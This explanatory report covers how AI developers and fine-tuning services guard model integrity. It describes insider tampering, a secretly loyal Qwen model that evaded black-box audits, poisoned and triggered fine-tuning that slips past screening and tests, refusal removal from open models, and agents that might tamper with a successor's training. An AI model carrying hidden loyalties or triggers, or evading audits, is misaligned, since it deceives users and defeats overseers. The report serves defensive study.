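If a model didn't reach the "High" danger threshold, OpenAI's framework ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a fine-tuned version unless there is reason to think its capabilities have increased significantly. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, decides unclear cases.

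None of these rules was designed to catch something like the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's framework, published ten days before the update, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The update made the model more flattering, but there is no sign that it made the model more dangerous in that sense.

The main triggers could also miss an update that weakens refusals, as Qi and colleagues found training on harmless data can do. Such an update might not meet Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's test for a new assessment, because the model would be no more capable than before. OpenAI does promise to review its safeguards if it finds evidence that they aren't working. Developers also test refusals outside these frameworks, so their actual testing may cover more than they have committed to.

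Outside reviewers have raised related concerns. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises some of the latest changes but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI for not stating how confident it must be that its safeguards work, which weakens the commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, is more sympathetic to Anthropic's decision to drop some firm commitments. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make promises it won't keep, but says the effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the new policy.

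Fast progress has also put pressure on OpenAI's rules. In April 2025 the company expected to revise its framework before any model reached "Critical", the higher of its two danger thresholds. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

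### Safety cases for training runs

By 2026 OpenAI was also asking for safety evidence before training finished. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra had made it more urgent to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. In September the company halted training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

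On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument about a system's risks, backed by evidence. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because models can develop unexpected behaviour as they become more capable.

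The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposed guidelines. Developers would check their training data, both by hand and with AI agents, and penalise models that exploit flaws in a test. Developers would also keep records that a model can't alter. A monitoring system would alert a staff member to dangerous behaviour and automatically pause the affected run. The guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage, not the later release of the model.

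In November, OpenAI described safety reviews for the later stages as well. A model must pass one before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's own staff, and another before public release.

The September proposal would be difficult to apply to a system like Cursor's, where training can continue after every release, because nobody can write and review a new safety case every five hours. The developer would instead have to make a safety case for the whole automated process, with limits on how far the model may change before a person reviews it. For Composer, one such limit might be that a sharp fall in the share of requests that lead to an edit stops the next release until someone finds the cause.

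## Who inside a developer can alter the weights

Testing an update helps only if the public gets the model the developer meant to release. Suppose an engineer who works on a popular chatbot wants it to recommend his sister's shoe shop. Whether he can change it to do so depends on what his employer lets him do with the weights.

### Reading, training and releasing

Reading the weights, starting training jobs and deploying checkpoints are separate permissions. Anyone with read access can copy the weights, and anyone who can start training jobs can produce a new checkpoint. Whoever can deploy a checkpoint decides which model the public uses.

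Suppose an engineer wants the deployed model to recommend a particular shop. Being able to read the weights wouldn't help him, because altering a stolen copy would affect only the people who used that copy. If he can train, he can make a checkpoint that favours the shop, but nobody will use it until someone releases it. If he can also release checkpoints, he can replace the approved one with his own.

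An insider who can edit the training data might need none of these permissions. He could add a few hundred conversations to a file. One colleague would then train the model on that file and another would release the result, both following the rules. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, treat poisoned data as the main way to tamper with a model. Outsiders can also try to poison data by publishing text that developers will collect from the web, but the data for later fine-tuning is mostly private, so poisoning it usually requires inside access.

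### Why preventing theft isn't enough

The best-known guide to protecting weights covers only theft. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to withstand stronger attackers than the last. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct methods of attack. The upper four levels include some measures that also make tampering harder:

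| Level | What it should withstand | Measures that also help against tampering |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Common attacks by outsiders, but not insiders | Keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access; frequent comparison of systems with a trusted baseline |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware protection for logs |
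| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone |

Other measures do little against tampering. RAND notes that the size of the weights makes theft easier to spot, and SL4 calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave. But someone tampering with the model brings an adapter in rather than taking the weights out, and an adapter can be thousands of times smaller than the model. SL3 also has staff work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult, but the engineer could submit a training job through that software and change the model without seeing the weights.

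RAND accepts that tampering matters but left it out of scope, and its follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), is about keeping research methods secret. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent set of levels for tampering, so a developer has no agreed standard for preventing tampering that it can claim to meet.

RAND calls its security levels for theft a rough tool that organisations can use to compare their own measures with experts' expectations. A developer's claim to meet SL3 is a self-assessment unless outsiders have tested it. SL3 requires tests, including insider attacks, by an elite external team with access to the system's design and code. A published result from such a team would be much stronger evidence than the developer's word. A claim to meet SL5 would need even stronger evidence, because RAND considered that level impossible in 2024. The first version of *SL5 Standard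 for AI Security* appeared in May 2026.

### What each control catches

Under the principle of least privilege, people get only the access their jobs require. If an engineer can train models but not release them, he can't replace the deployed model with his own checkpoint, and neither can a hacker who steals his password. He can still misuse the access he has, because people who train models have to be able to change them. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some wanted the number in the low tens, while others thought such a large reduction was unnecessary or unworkable.

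Two-person approval stops an engineer from acting alone, because a second authorised person must agree before a job runs or a checkpoint goes live. However, the second person will probably see a request and some test results, and can't find a preference for a particular shoe shop, for example, by looking at billions of weights. Banerjee and Aarne want the developer to check independently that the model in service matches the approved checkpoint, and to record who approved it, what tests it passed and how it should behave.

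Approval requirements are weakest against senior staff. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. A boss who stood to gain from a change to the weights might also get to choose the second approver.

Logs of training jobs help investigators find out who ran which job on which data, though they don't prevent tampering. They are useful only if the engineer can't edit them and somebody reads them. In an essay of his own, Banerjee notes that developers routinely save checkpoints and record the loss for each. Random damage to the weights would show up as a sudden jump in the loss, but he suspects that some developers are moving too fast to check. Training a model to slightly prefer one shop might not change the loss noticeably.

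Signing helps a developer detect swapped checkpoints. Software calculates the approved checkpoint's hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and an authorised person signs the hash with a secret cryptographic key. The computers that run the model can regularly recalculate the hash and compare it with the signed one. The engineer's checkpoint would fail this test, and so would the approved checkpoint with his adapter merged into it. If he ran the adapter separately, the main file would still match, so the developer has to sign adapters too.

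A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since someone signed it. If an engineer had already poisoned the training data, his colleagues would sign the poisoned model. Hashes are also much less useful during training, because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed version to compare them with.

Records of the data and code behind each version help fill this gap. A developer can keep the data in storage that nobody can overwrite, record where every example came from and log each change. If users later complain about shoe recommendations, investigators can trace the examples to the engineer. In principle they could also repeat the training and compare the weights, but two runs with the same data and code usually differ slightly, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

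Saving every intermediate version would make the record more complete, but Banerjee and Aarne expect storage to be a major obstacle. Saving the weights of a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro at each of 10,000 steps would take at least 16 petabytes, while saving a 35-megabyte adapter at each of 100 steps would take 3.5 gigabytes. Developers could therefore keep complete records of small fine-tuning jobs now, even if they can't for their largest training runs.

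### The change to Grok's system prompt

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users of X about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the company said that someone had modified Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not prevent this change, although a system prompt edit is much easier to review than a new set of weights.

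On this account nobody touched the weights, so xAI could fix Grok by restoring the old prompt. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but said that this change had "circumvented" it. A rule that staff must get approval is weaker than software that refuses to load an unapproved version, and RAND's SL3 calls for enforcement by software. Signed checkpoints wouldn't have helped, because the prompt isn't part of the checkpoint file, so developers need to control prompt changes as well.

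xAI promised extra checks on employees and began publishing Grok's system prompts. It had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident that February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), so whatever it did after the first incident did not prevent the second. The explanation comes from xAI itself. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company didn't say what had happened to the staff responsible.

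Publishing the prompts lets anyone read the changes, although outsiders can't confirm that the published text is the one in use.

### Hidden loyalties

The engineer's plan is a small version of what researchers call a secret loyalty, in which a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines a much more serious version. According to the summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), it argues that models secretly loyal to the leaders of institutions would make it easier for a small group to seize power.

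Banerjee is unsure how dangerous the simplest hidden behaviours are. Testers would probably notice if a model recommended the sister's shop whenever anyone mentioned shoes. They probably wouldn't notice if it needed an obscure code word first, but then the shop would gain few customers. He worries more about a code word that switches off a very capable model's refusals, because one person could use it to do great harm.

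In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) is most concerned in the long term about a model that works out for itself how to serve its master. This would succeed only if someone could reliably train in the loyalty and others found it hard to prove that it was there. Banerjee finds both conditions plausible but is fairly uncertain. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* says that early work has shown only narrow loyalties to be feasible. It is still unclear whether current methods can produce a model that judges for itself when to act. Banerjee also argues that defenders have structural advantages, though they still have work to do.

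Lamerton and Roger built models with narrow loyalties to see whether auditors could find them. They fine-tuned three Qwen models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the model encouraged the user to act. The training data also included near misses, such as similar conversations about a different politician, in which the model refused. In new conversations, the models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time when they were supposed to, and at most 2.5% of the time in near misses.

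The researchers then tested the models without examining their weights or training data. They used five methods, including asking about loyalties directly and writing the start of the model's answer for it, and collected 30 answers per method for each model. None of the answers revealed a loyalty, even when the questions assumed the auditor knew what kind of user would activate it. A method that worked almost 10% of the time could still fail 30 times in a row, but all five methods failed on every model. When the auditor knew the politician's name but not what activated the loyalty, the highest success rate was 17%.

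An auditor who didn't know the beneficiary's name could test every plausible combination of beneficiary and activating condition. With 50 people and 20 conditions, there would be 1,000 combinations, and 20 test conversations for each would make 20,000 conversations. The auditor would also need to compare the results with those of a clean model, because some models that hadn't been trained to be loyal still gave answers that looked loyal. Lamerton and Roger think examining a model's internal activations may work better, but they didn't test it.

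Checking the training data worked better. The researchers mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, drew random samples of 100, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each conversation was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 3.125%, one of the three with the highest rating was poisoned, so a person who read all three would have found the problem.

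Checking a random sample of 100 conversations can only work if the sample includes a poisoned one. If 3.125% of the conversations are poisoned, there is a 96% chance that it will. If only one in a thousand were poisoned, the chance would be about 10%, and the developer would have to check far more of the data.

The poisoned conversations were also easy to recognise as harmful because they encouraged political violence, sabotage or terrorism. Recommendations for a shoe shop would look much more innocent. Number sequences can transmit misalignment between models without containing anything a reader would object to. In another experiment Banerjee describes, researchers trained a model on harmless-looking data about the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the evil Terminator from the first film. A developer therefore can't rely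 on reading the data, and should also limit who can add to it.

### When AI agents do the training work

AI agents now help build new models. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, who reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. This is one engineer's account of his own work, and an agent can write code without having permission to train or release a model. But a developer that wants an agent to prepare data or run experiments has to give it some of the permissions an engineer would have.

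*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) treats AI systems as a new kind of insider and draws on personnel security, the measures organisations use against risks from trusted staff. The paper concedes that human insiders remain hard to manage after decades of effort. Some of the usual deterrents don't apply to AI systems. Banerjee and Aarne list criminal prosecution as the consequence for a human insider, and retraining or decommissioning for an AI system.

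Agents could also overwhelm a system of approvals. If they start 200 training jobs a day and a person spends three minutes on each, the reviews take ten hours. The reviewer will soon be tempted to approve everything. A developer could let agents run small experiments without human approval and require it only for changes to shared training data and for releases.

Using a second agent as the approver would be quicker but less safe, because two agents running on the same checkpoint would share any hidden loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work. A developer could similarly have another company's model review its agents' requests, though that model might have its own flaws.

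An agent might also tamper with the training of its successor to pass on its own goals. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models at the time probably couldn't do this but might soon be able to. OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems when they hacked Hugging Face, not a successor's training, but the incident is a reason to tighten permissions before an agent tries to tamper with training. A developer can start by giving agents no access to the signing keys and no permission to release a checkpoint.

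## How hosted fine-tuning services control their customers

A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service can change how a model behaves without the access that the developer's own engineers need. The provider therefore has to decide how much to trust a training file from someone it doesn't know.

### From upload to private variant

If the shop wants to train a provider's model on its 400 questions and short answers, it first needs an account. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), any developer on a paid plan could fine-tune GPT‑4o when the service launched in August 2024, so the main requirement was a means of payment. Training cost $25 per million tokens. If each of the shop's examples has 100 tokens and the software goes through the file twice, the job uses 80,000 tokens and costs $2, which is too little to deter someone with bad intentions.

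The shop then uploads its file, and the provider's software screens it. Microsoft does this automatically while importing the data. If the software finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the shop gets a message naming the categories, such as violence or self-harm. Microsoft doesn't charge for these failed jobs.

If the file passes, the provider trains the model. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* explains that the company uses LoRA, so the training produces a small adapter. Microsoft then tests the tuned model for harmful responses, and the shop can use it in its chatbot only if it passes.

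OpenAI told customers in its announcement that tuned models would remain "entirely under your control". Customers decide what their tuned models are for, and they own their data. But the weights stay on OpenAI's computers, and customers can't move them to another provider. Even if OpenAI handed over an adapter, it would be of little use without the base model, which OpenAI keeps secret.

A provider that works with open-weight models can give customers the tuned weights. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) describes one such service from the cloud company Crusoe. The customer gets the weights in a standard file format and can run them on Crusoe's machines or download them. A customer who downloads the model can keep using it even if the provider retires it, but the provider can no longer see how anyone uses it.

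### Screening the training data

Screening catches the crudest attack, in which a customer uploads harmful requests paired with helpful answers, before the provider has spent anything on training.

Customers complain that OpenAI's screening also blocks harmless files. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer said a rejected file was clean and asked what had triggered the block. Another complained that OpenAI could block a dataset a month after the customer had finished perfecting it. A customer in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* had first run the data through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged almost none of it. These are customers' own accounts of files that others can't inspect, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

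Simple arithmetic may explain some of the rejections. Suppose a screen wrongly flags one harmless example in a thousand and rejects any file that contains a flag. The chance that it rejects a clean file of n examples is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 33% for the shop's 400 examples and more than 99% for a file of 5,000. A provider can avoid this by tolerating a few flags, but then an attacker can slip in a few harmful examples. It doesn't take many. When Lu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples of which 50 were harmful, the model gave harmful answers to 67.9% of their test prompts.

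Screens also detect some kinds of harmful content better than others. OpenAI has published scores for its public moderation model, on a scale where 1 is perfect, that combine how much harmful text the model finds with how many of its flags are correct. The model scored 0.950 on sexual content, 0.747 on illicit advice and 0.637 on threatening harassment. OpenAI has not said that it screens training files with this model, and the customer whose file passed the public model's check but failed the training-file screen had reason to think OpenAI uses something stricter.

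Screening can miss harmful datasets in which no single example looks wrong. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data can weaken a model's refusals, and training on lists of numbers generated by a misaligned model can make another model misaligned. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a deliberate attacker may also use a dataset that looks completely harmless. A stricter screen would reject more of the shop's files without solving this problem.

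### Adding safety examples

A provider can mix its own examples of refusals into the customer's data. This reduces accidental damage to the model's safety, though in Qi and colleagues' experiment GPT-3.5 Turbo was still less safe than before fine-tuning.

Adding safety examples to the customer's training data helps much less against a customer who is trying to remove the model's refusals. *MetaDefense* (Jiang and Pan, 2025) tested a version called BackdoorAlign, in which the provider puts a secret phrase in front of its safety examples and later adds the same phrase to users' requests to trigger the refusals. One tenth of the customer's data was harmful. When harmful requests were worded plainly, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 36.2% of the time with BackdoorAlign and 38.8% without it. When the attacker disguised the requests by telling the model to begin its answer in a compliant way, the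 rates were 79.0% with BackdoorAlign and 78.2% without it. Jiang and Pan were comparing BackdoorAlign with their own method, so another team might get better results from it.

The added examples can also make a model worse at its intended task. BackdoorAlign cut Qwen-2.5-3B's average accuracy on three harmless tasks from 73.6% to 68.8% in the test with plainly worded requests. A false alarm here means that the shop's bot refuses a harmless question. The shop may find this harder to trace than a rejected file because it didn't write the examples that caused the refusal.

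### Testing the tuned model

Testing the finished model can reveal that it has stopped refusing harmful requests, whatever the training data looked like. Microsoft tests fine-tuned models before deployment. OpenAI said in 2024 that it tested them continuously, which would let it run new tests on older models. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the checks cover all fine-tuned models.

Safety test results can be inconsistent. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a GPT-4.1 mini model fine-tuned to plan data analysis had failed OpenAI's safety test. The customer then repeated an earlier job that had passed, with the same data, random seed and settings, and this time it failed. A reply in the thread said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this happening again, so the fault may have been in the test.

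Some inconsistent verdicts are unavoidable when a model is near a safety test's pass mark. Suppose a provider asks a tuned model 300 harmful questions, drawn afresh for each test, and fails any model that gives more than ten harmful answers. A model with a true harmful-answer rate of 3% would give nine on average but would still fail about 29% of the time, so a customer could submit the same job twice and get different verdicts. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study of 150 tuned checkpoints, suggests that fine-tuning itself makes such results less consistent.

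Tests also miss behaviour they don't provoke. Lu and colleagues trained a model to give harmful answers only when a request contained a trigger. Its answers to harmful requests were harmful 3.2% of the time without the trigger and 65.7% of the time with it. A provider that didn't know the trigger would see only the lower rate and might well approve the model.

### Monitoring use

Someone who trains a model with a hidden trigger has to use the trigger eventually, and the provider can then see both the request and the answer. Monitoring can therefore catch harmful use that screening and testing missed. OpenAI may delay its response to a suspicious user while it runs extra checks, and it withholds the whole answer if the response fails them. For clearer violations, OpenAI can cut off an individual user. A business can send an identifier for each of its users with their requests, so that OpenAI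 can block one user without shutting down the business's application.

Monitoring delays every reply it checks, even when its verdict is right. When it wrongly blocks a reply, the customer gets no answer. If the shoe shop's bot writes 20,000 replies a month and monitoring wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, this will happen 20 times a month.

Monitoring works best at detecting forbidden subjects. A model that gives slightly bad financial advice, or keeps recommending a particular shop, may never produce a message that looks like abuse. Monitoring also depends on the provider running the model, so it ends if the customer downloads the weights.

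Published attacks have passed all these kinds of checks. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) argued that closed models which customers can fine-tune are "much closer" to open models in risk than policymakers assumed. This is fair as to what a customer may be able to train a model to do, but a provider can still switch off a private variant afterwards, which nobody can do to a downloaded copy.

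Li and colleagues found that a defence applied at one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks aimed at another. Providers therefore have good reason to use several kinds of check, including new ones that work during training or while the model answers.

### MetaDefense

Jiang and Pan noticed that a safety-trained model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests were easy to tell apart, even when an attacker had disguised the harmful ones, but the model didn't use this difference to refuse them. Their method, MetaDefense, trains the model to state whether each request is harmful or harmless before responding to it.

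The provider's software compares the probabilities of the two answers and refuses if "harmful" is more likely. If it isn't, the model starts its response, and the software stops it at intervals to ask whether the response so far is harmful. The number of tokens before the next check is

k = γ × P("harmless")

where γ sets the longest gap, usually 32 tokens. If the model gives "harmless" a probability of 95%, it writes about 30 tokens before the next check. At 60%, it writes about 19.

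The provider must do this training before offering the model to customers. Jiang and Pan used 5,000 examples with harmful requests, half of them answered and half refused, and 5,000 harmless examples from Alpaca. To simulate a customer, they then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples. A tenth of these were harmful, and the rest were for sorting reviews, sorting news stories or solving school mathematics problems. In most tests, the harmful requests were disguised in a way that the provider's training hadn't included.

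The table shows the average share of Llama-2-7B's answers that were harmful after the attack. Booster is a safety training method meant to resist harmful fine-tuning, and Llama Guard is a separate filter model.

| How the attacker worded the requests | Ordinary safety training | Booster with Llama Guard | MetaDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 38.8% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Telling the model to start with a compliant phrase | 78.2% | 22.2% | 1.7% |
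| As role play | 58.9% | 27.3% | 7.2% |
| Telling the model not to refuse | 60.2% | 29.5% | 4.1% |

MetaDefense also did well on two 3-billion-parameter models from the Qwen and Llama families, where its worst result was 11.1%. It had almost no effect on Llama-2's accuracy on the harmless tasks. Answering a mathematics question took 3.67 seconds, compared with 3.62 for the model with ordinary safety training.

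The check before the response wrongly flagged at most 1.38% of the reviews and none of the news stories or mathematics problems. These are easy cases, however, because they don't resemble dangerous requests. The shop would want to know how often the method refuses harmless questions that could look dangerous, such as those about moth spray and kitchen knives.

Jiang and Pan also trained a separate classifier on the same kind of data. This simpler defence stopped harmful answers just as well as MetaDefense, keeping the rate below 1% for every disguise on Llama-2. They prefer MetaDefense because the classifier was as large as the model it guarded and doubled the memory needed, from 26.3 to 52.6 gigabytes. This matters less to a big provider, which could share one classifier among thousands of private variants. The classifier also has the advantage that customers can't train it. With MetaDefense,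 the customer's fine-tuning changes the same weights used to judge requests. A customer who learned the wording of the question could try adding training examples that answer "harmless" every time.

### Safety Anchor

*Safety Anchor*, by Lu and colleagues, describes a method that penalises drift during training in the model's final hidden state on a few harmful prompts, called anchors. The method suits a hosted service because the provider runs the training software and can apply the penalty without reading the customer's file.

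With eight anchors and data that was 10% harmful, 5.7% of the model's answers were harmful, compared with 25.1% under the token limit that Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024. When Lu and colleagues varied the harmful share of the data from 5% to 30%, their method kept the rate of harmful answers between 4.1% and 8.2%. One randomly chosen anchor worked nearly as well as eight. Lu and colleagues think this is because the model's last layer represents very different harmful requests in much the same way, so holding one representation in place also holds the others.

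The penalty had to be applied to the last layer to be effective. When the researchers applied it to an earlier layer, more than half of the answers were still harmful, because training could change the later layers to bypass it. After the last layer, there are no more layers to change before the model produces its output.

The method also reduced the damage from a hidden trigger, the case a test before deployment is most likely to miss. With the trigger present, harmful answers fell from 65.7% to 4.7%, while accuracy on the harmless task fell by less than one percentage point. Eight anchors added about 7% overhead to training, and 16 or more added between 18% and 39%.

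Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can only preserve refusals the base model already had, and that it does not protect against prompts later designed to get around them. A service with a rate of 5% or 6% would also still need monitoring, because an attacker can reword a request that the model refuses.

Both teams tested their methods only on open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest models providers sell, and only against attacks they designed themselves. Of the training defences described here, only adding refusals has been tested on a commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. A provider could try the newer methods on its own models at modest cost, and the results so far justify doing so. They don't show that either method would withstand a customer who knew how it worked.

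### OpenAI closes its service

OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and is now shutting the service down in stages. It barred new users on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it barred organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model for 60 days. The remaining users can start new fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027.

Existing fine-tuned variants stop working when their base models are retired. According to OpenAI's list of retirements, variants of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini are scheduled to shut down on 23 October 2026, and those of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. A customer that trained a GPT-4.1 variant just before the January training deadline would have about eight days to use it on the standard service.

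OpenAI announced the January shutdowns on 14 October, giving three months' notice instead of the six its policy normally requires. OpenAI didn't say in the list whether the policy's exception for safety or compliance concerns applied.

OpenAI says it is closing the service because customers need it less. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes a company email telling developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats" and that prompting is now cheaper and faster. That explanation is plausible for the shop, whose two-sentence rule would fit in a system prompt.

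Customers have guessed at other motives. One in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* wondered if the company wanted to save money, and another in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* guessed that it was short of graphics processors. OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention safety, so attributing the closure to safety is also speculation, although the closure does remove one way of weakening its models' refusals and the cost of guarding against it.

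The decline in demand may not extend to companies with their own machine-learning teams. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, who sees a few companies, such as Cursor, training models more than ever while most others now work on the prompts, tools and tests around a model.

### Where customers can still fine-tune

In May 2026, Sawers listed Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude (through Amazon Bedrock) among the closed models businesses could still tune. Microsoft offers a wider mix of closed and open models. It extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers and said it would be the only company still offering this from April 2026. New customers had until 31 March to join. Microsoft also supports tuned models for a period after it retires their base models, which OpenAI's standard service doesn't.

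| Provider | What customers can tune | Where the tuned weights go |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Older GPT models, for active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | They stay with OpenAI |
| Microsoft | Closed models such as GPT-4.1 mini and open ones such as Llama 3.3 70B | Microsoft runs them as a private variant |
| Google Cloud | Gemini | They stay with Google |
| Amazon Bedrock | Models including Claude | Amazon stores and manages them |
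| Crusoe | A selection of open-weight models | The customer can download them |

Google Cloud also offers full fine-tuning, whereas Microsoft uses LoRA. Thinking Machines and Fireworks sell fine-tuning of open-weight models, and in 2025 both let customers download what they had trained.

The shop is mainly choosing between a more capable closed model that it can never download and an open-weight model that it can keep. A provider's checks are also more effective on closed models. Microsoft can refuse to deploy a GPT-4.1 mini variant that fails its tests, and the customer has no other copy. If a provider rejects a training file meant for an open-weight model, the customer can download the same model and train it without any screening.

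## What safeguards survive once weights are public

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up most of the controls that a hosted service depends on. Any safeguards that remain are in the weights, on the sites that distribute them, or in the software that other people run with the model.

### What ends at release

Suppose a developer learns that its model gives dangerous advice about mixing cleaning products. If the developer hosts the model, it can add a filter that afternoon, look for users who received the advice, and later move everyone to a corrected checkpoint. If the weights are public, the developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't make people install it, and anyone who has the old file can keep using it.

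Shivam notes in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer monitor or restrict how people use the model, which can run offline.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The provider can see requests and answers | Only the person running the copy can see them |
| Account bans | The provider can cut off a user | There is no account to close |
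| Patches | A new checkpoint can reach everyone | A new version reaches those who choose to install it |
| Recall | The provider can switch the model off | The developer can take down its own files, but not other people's copies |
| Trained refusals | They can weaken if a customer fine-tunes the model | They last until someone trains or edits them away |
| Gaps in the model's knowledge | They remain unless the provider or a customer fills them | They remain until someone supplies the missing material |
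| Filters around the model | The provider runs them | The holder runs them, or nobody does |

### How many modified models there are

Removing a model's refusals used to take time and expertise. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a 2026 Financial Times report published in the Irish Times, describes how the Financial Times removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, with a free tool and no specialist hardware. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool, told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 modified models and had downloaded them 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

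WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report, gives a second count, from Hugging Face's own listings. The site listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, compared with about 600 in 2024. The two counts probably overlap, so adding them would count some models twice.

The numbers are good evidence that removing refusals has become easy and popular, but much weaker evidence about harm. Weidmann's figures average about 3,700 downloads per model, but one enthusiast may try twenty models, and an automated system may download the same file every time it restarts. Many of the listed models could also be different sizes or formats of the same few originals. But neither count includes altered models that people keep private, and someone planning a crime has little reason to publish his copy.

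The people supplying the evidence also have an interest in the results. Weidmann objects to a few large companies deciding what models may say, and a high count makes his tool look successful. The Financial Times and Alice, a company that sells safety testing to AI developers, tested modified models together. The models responded to requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation that the originals were trained to refuse. This shows that the refusals were gone, but not that the technical answers were correct or more useful than search results.

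Evidence of misuse is still anecdotal. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack. Alice found a cybercrime forum user recommending Weidmann's tool to another who wanted help with scam calls. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher, worries more about modified models encouraging attackers than informing them, because some respond to violent plans with enthusiasm. Modified models also have legitimate uses. Security researchers can use them to study attacks, and Hunter says the police could use them to simulate terrorist plots.

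Only hosting sites can still restrict access to a model after its release. Hugging Face can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes, according to the International AI Safety Report, as cited by WXXI News. GitHub, which hosts Weidmann's tool, told the Financial Times that it bans content directly supporting unlawful attacks but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational and security value.

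A stricter policy would mainly affect casual users. If Hugging Face removed every modified copy of Llama 3.3, people could still download the original and make a new modified copy in ten minutes. Weidmann is already working to keep his tool available if the sites take modified models down. But many people won't make even a small effort, so removing the copies could still reduce impulsive use.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

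If anyone can remove a model's refusals, testing whether the released version refuses harmful requests is a poor measure of the harm it could do. So before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

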